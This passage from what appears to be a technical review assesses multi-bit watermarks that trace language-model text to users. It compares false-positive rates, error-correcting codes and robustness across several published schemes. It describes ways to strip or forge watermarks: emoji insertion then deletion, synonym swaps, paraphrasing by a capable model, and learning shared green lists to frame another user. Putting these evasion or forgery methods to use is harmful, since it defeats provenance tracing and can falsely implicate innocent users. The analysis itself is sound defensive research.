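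The 10% tests use only about three more edits than the average robust bound of 17. In the example text with 30 green pairs per segment, 20 evenly spread replacements would cause a misread only about 0.4% of the time. The 10% failure rate after copy-paste suggests that many texts were much less green than the example or had unevenly filled segments. A provider that wants to rely on the guarantee has to check the bound of each text, because the average doesn't show which texts are weaker.

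Qu and colleagues left the two full-search schemes out of these tests because the schemes are slow. But at 20 bits they take only a few seconds per text, and their messages may well have survived editing better, because every token is evidence for the whole message.

The paraphrasing result also depends on how much the paraphraser changes, since the 10% setting did not apply to that test. Later independent tests with heavier rewriting were less favourable. Qu and colleagues excluded rewriting by hand, arguing that someone who uses a language model to save work will not want to rewrite its output. This is plausible for mass phishing, but less so for a fraudster who needs a single convincing letter.

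Qu and colleagues also excluded an attack described by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. They object that the emojis make the text hard to read, but deleting them makes it readable again. The deletion also creates new pairs of neighbouring words almost everywhere in the text, so the message is lost. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attack completely breaks watermarks whose green list depends on the previous token, while watermarks with a fixed list withstand it.

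## Where the scheme fails

All the tests described so far started with text that carried a message. Most text a provider scans will carry no message, but the detector returns an ID for it too. In later tests, the message was much harder to read when the bias was weak or when a capable model had rewritten the text.

### Text that carries no watermark

Some value always has the highest count in each segment, even when a person wrote the text, and Qu and colleagues' procedure never checks whether the text contains a message.

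Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B with δ from 1.5 to 6, under synonym substitution and paraphrasing. They report that the detector flagged 90% to 98% of unwatermarked texts and 92% to 100% of watermarked ones. They tried every possible threshold, but none separated the two groups, because any threshold that removed false positives removed correct detections at the same rate.

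These results are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues do not state what counted as a false positive for this scheme or which score they compared with the threshold. They attribute these results to the error-correcting code, which turns noisy segments into the nearest valid message, but the code accounts for much less than 90%.

If the six 5-bit segments of the default code come out at random, a strict decoder still returns some ID about 18% of the time. The decoder accepts a result only if that result is a valid encoded message or differs from one in a single segment, so each valid message accounts for 1 + 6 × 31 = 187 results. There are 32⁴ valid messages and 32⁶ possible results, so the accepted share is 187 × 32⁴ / 32⁶ = 187/1024.

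The same kind of calculation accurately predicts the false positive rate of a simple detector that Kim and colleagues built for comparison, which accepts any valid codeword in any block of text. The calculation gives 49% for 200-token texts and 83% for 500-token texts, and they measured about 50% and 82% to 84%. The rate above 90% for Qu and colleagues' scheme therefore probably comes from a much more lenient rule than strict decoding, perhaps one that counted almost any output as a detection.

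An 18% rate would still be far too high if every ID belonged to someone. With 10,000 registered users among the 2²⁰ possible IDs, most IDs decoded from unwatermarked text belong to nobody, and about 0.17% of such texts, or 1,700 per million, would be falsely attributed to a real user. With a million users, the rate rises to about 17%. Longer IDs greatly reduce this rate. With 32-bit messages and the corresponding code, a strict decoder accepts only 2.3% of random results, so even with 180 million users, only about 0.1% of unwatermarked texts would be attributed to one of them.

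The detector already has the counts it needs to test whether a watermark is present. In unwatermarked text, the best of 32 values in a segment of 33 pairs gets about 22 matches, so the six winning counts total about 134, with a standard deviation of 3.4. A watermarked text with 30 green pairs per segment has a total of 180. A threshold of 150 would easily separate the two and, if pairs were independent, would flag fewer than one unwatermarked text in a thousand. Heavy editing would bring the totals closer together, but some threshold on this score would probably still work. The finding of Kim and colleagues is probably specific to the score they used.

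A provider would have to set such a threshold by testing human-written text, because repeated word pairs make high counts more common than the formula predicts. Gloaguen and colleagues ran two multi-bit detectors, including Yoo and colleagues', on 1,000 human-written news passages. Both produced more false positives than their formulas predicted.

Kim and colleagues credit the general argument to Fu and Russell (2025), who call it the false detection problem. If a single search has to both find a watermark and identify a user, every possible message adds to the risk of a false match, just as every extra key does.

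A provider can also add **check bits** to the message, which depend on the rest of it, as the last digit of a credit card number does. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that a random message passes c check bits with a probability of about 2^−c, but that these bits take up room the ID could have used. For example, a 32-bit message could hold a 20-bit ID and 12 check bits. With strict decoding, about 6 unwatermarked texts in a million would then yield an ID. On unedited text, the 12 extra bits lower the match rate of Qu and colleagues' scheme by less than four percentage points, which seems a small loss. If the check fails, though, the investigator doesn't learn which bits are wrong.

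Kim and colleagues' scheme, BREW, divides the text into blocks of 31 tokens. A BCH code turns a 6-bit message into a 31-bit codeword and can correct up to seven wrong bits. Each token in a block carries one bit of the codeword. The vocabulary split depends on the block's number and the key, so changing one token doesn't affect the next token's list. The detector first takes a vote across the blocks to choose a message. It then works out which codeword each block should contain if that message is right, and counts the blocks that match. Since an inserted or deleted word moves all later tokens out of place, the detector also tries reading the text shifted by a few tokens.

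With 10% of words replaced by synonyms of the same token length, BREW detected 96.5% of watermarked 200-token texts and flagged 2% of unwatermarked ones. But each shift the detector tries is another chance for an accidental match, and the false positive rate reached 32% in 500-token texts with shifts of up to five tokens.

Even the 2% may be too favourable for tracing an unknown user. In the experiments, a text counted as watermarked if a single block matched. A random block matches a codeword known in advance 0.17% of the time, so about 1% of 200-token texts have a match, close to the 1.1% to 1.3% that Kim and colleagues measured without edits. But if the detector has to recover the message from the text, one match proves nothing, because the message may have come from that same block. Any text with one decodable block would then pass, and the rate would return to about 49%. The measured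 rates therefore suggest that the detector in the experiments was given the codewords in advance.

Requiring two matching blocks would largely solve this. By a rough estimate, at most 3% of unwatermarked 200-token texts would then pass, even with all 64 messages and all the shifts. Kim and colleagues tested this stricter rule as an option and found that it lowered the share of watermarked texts detected from 81.5% to 55% after 10% of words had been replaced by synonyms with more tokens.

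BREW also carries much less information. Six bits distinguish only 64 users. A longer ID can be spread over several blocks, but that leaves fewer blocks to confirm each part.

### A weaker bias

The default bias, δ = 6, seems to change the text more than Qu and colleagues' own quality tests suggest. Kim and colleagues compared outputs with reference texts using BLEU, which measures overlapping wording. The score was 31.8 without a watermark, 26.4 with the scheme at δ = 2, and 10.1 at δ = 6. Good text with different wording also gets a low BLEU score, but perplexity rose too, from 13.0 at δ = 2 to 23.5 at δ = 6. A provider that cares about quality therefore has reason to choose a weaker bias.

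Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 questions from an online forum, answers of 250 to 350 tokens and 32-bit messages. For their main comparison, they set every watermark to a strength that barely affected text quality. They generated texts with Qu and colleagues' scheme at every whole-number δ from 1 to 6, but do not say which value they used in that comparison.

After 10% of the words were randomly deleted, the scheme's bit accuracy was 0.511, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Yoo and colleagues' scheme reached 0.609, and Gloaguen and colleagues' own scheme reached 0.707.

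The segment design accounts for part of this gap. For 32 bits, the code uses six segments of 8 bits, so the correct value of each has to outscore 255 others. If it narrowly falls short, the detector picks a value whose green lists are unrelated to the correct ones, and about half of its eight bits are wrong. A detector that read about 2% of the segments correctly and guessed the rest would have a bit accuracy of 0.511. Yoo and colleagues' scheme decodes each small piece of the message by a separate vote, so it still gets more than half the bits right when the signal is weak.

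This advantage helps little in tracing a user. The best bit accuracy in the test was 0.707, which gives about a 1 in 65,000 chance of getting all 32 bits right if errors are independent. Gloaguen and colleagues report that hardly any whole messages survived under any scheme after 10% of words were edited.

They also compared the schemes at equal quality, using each scheme's best setting within a perplexity limit. Unwatermarked answers had a perplexity of 3.15. The table gives the bit accuracy after 20% of the words were deleted.

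| Scheme | Perplexity up to 4 | Up to 6 | Up to 8 | Up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 51.0% | 54.8% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Yoo and colleagues | 64.3% | 72.4% | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 71.3% | 79.4% | 83.7% | 88.1% |

A weak bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the higher limits also allow strong settings. The results for Qu and colleagues' scheme are lower than its design suggests. Suppose 90% of pairs are green before editing. After 20% of the words are removed, about 80% of the remaining pairs are original, so 82% are green. In a segment of 40 pairs, the correct value gets about 33 matches and the best wrong value about 29, so most segments should still be readable.

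Perhaps the texts were much less green than that, since Llama's answers were very predictable. The implementation may also have differed. Gloaguen and colleagues say that watermarks usually derive their lists from the last three tokens, whereas Qu and colleagues use only the last one. With three, each deletion affects more lists, and the correct value in this example would get only about 28 matches. Gloaguen and colleagues do not say how many tokens their version of the scheme used, so it would be worth checking the code before relying on these figures.

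On unedited text, however, Qu and colleagues' scheme recovered whole messages more often than Yoo and colleagues' scheme, which Gloaguen and colleagues attribute to its error-correcting code. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured quality on tasks where wording matters more than in essays. Without a watermark, Llama solved 46.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Among settings that kept Llama's score above 40%, Qu and colleagues' scheme recovered 6.0% of 32-bit messages, the most of any earlier scheme, compared with 17.3% for Gloaguen and colleagues' own. At settings that reduced accuracy further in programming and school mathematics, Qu and colleagues' scheme could outperform Gloaguen and colleagues'.

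Gloaguen and colleagues address this by making every token carry every bit. At each step, the program splits the vocabulary in two once for each bit of the message, then favours tokens that match more of the message's bits. The detector takes a majority vote on each bit over the whole text. Misreading one bit doesn't affect the others, and a statistical test for each bit indicates which ones an investigator can trust. After 20% word deletion, with perplexity up to 6, 43% of bits were both correct and significant at the 1% level, compared with 13.5% for Yoo and colleagues' scheme. This could narrow a list of millions of accounts, but not to a single account.

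### Heavy rewriting

When Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini paraphrase the texts, the bit accuracy of every scheme fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing. Stronger watermark settings hardly helped. With perplexity up to 12, Qu and colleagues' scheme reached 50.5% and the best scheme 52.4%. In their own paraphrasing test, however, Qu and colleagues recovered the whole message from 80% of the texts.

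The paraphraser is the most likely cause of the difference in results, although the two experiments also differ in model, bias and message length. With 20-bit messages, Qu and colleagues' segments have 32 possible values instead of 256, which makes the correct one easier to find, but 12 extra bits would not reduce an 80% match rate to chance. The later test also allowed strong biases, because its limits on perplexity were higher.

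A match rate of 80% is possible only if much of the original wording survives, which makes the paraphrase closer to a light copy-edit than to a rewrite. In the earlier example with 30 green pairs in every segment of 33, the detector would recover the message from about 80% of texts if about 70% of the neighbouring pairs were unchanged. If fewer pairs were green, even more would have to survive.

Tests by Kim and colleagues also support this. BREW recovered the full message from 76% of texts reworded by a paraphraser based on T5, a language model from 2020. BREW reads each token by its position, so in those texts at least one 31-token block must have kept roughly half of its tokens in place, or shifted together by a few positions, whereas GPT-5 mini evidently changed far more.

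Anyone can now have a capable model rewrite a text at almost no cost, so the later result better indicates what someone trying to remove the watermark can do. The 80% figure is more relevant to someone who lightly polishes a text without trying to remove the watermark.

More error correction would not help when almost no original pairs are left. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest choosing the vocabulary splits by the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens, so that a rewritten sentence could produce the same split. They note that this would work with their encoding but did not test it. They call robust multi-bit watermarking at ordinary text lengths and low distortion an open problem.

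### Naming the wrong user

The decoder can return a wrong ID, which is worse for an investigator than no ID. The code can repair only one error. With two random errors, a strict decoder usually finds no valid message nearby and can report a failure. But about 13% of the time, the result is within one segment of a different valid message, and the decoder returns that message's ID without warning.

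Misreading a watermark can produce the wrong ID. If the provider has assigned 10,000 IDs at random out of a million, fewer than 1% of these wrong IDs belong to anyone, but if it has assigned nearly all of them, almost every wrong ID belongs to a real person. Sparse IDs and check bits therefore protect against false attribution from misread watermarks as well as from unwatermarked text.

Someone may also want to make a text trace to another user. Qu and colleagues argue that the scheme resists forgery, but they assume that the hash function takes the whole ID as input. In fact, accounts with the same value in a segment share the green lists for that segment.

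Users often share segment values. With six segments of 32 values each, two random users have about a 17% chance of matching in at least one segment. Among 10,000 users, about 310 have any given value in a given segment.

Only the combination of segments is therefore unique to one user, and the argument does not cover combinations. Forgery may still be hard, because an attacker would have to learn green lists from the model's output and write fluent text with them. But the paper doesn't estimate how much output that would take, so its claim that the watermark resists forgery is unproven.

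Hashing the whole ID at every step would restore the argument but also bring back the slow search through every ID. A defence that needs less computation is to keep the IDs random and secret and compute the check bits with a secret key. An attacker would then not know which segment values belong to the intended victim, and a mixture of segments from several accounts would usually fail the check. Qu and colleagues did not include or test such a defence.
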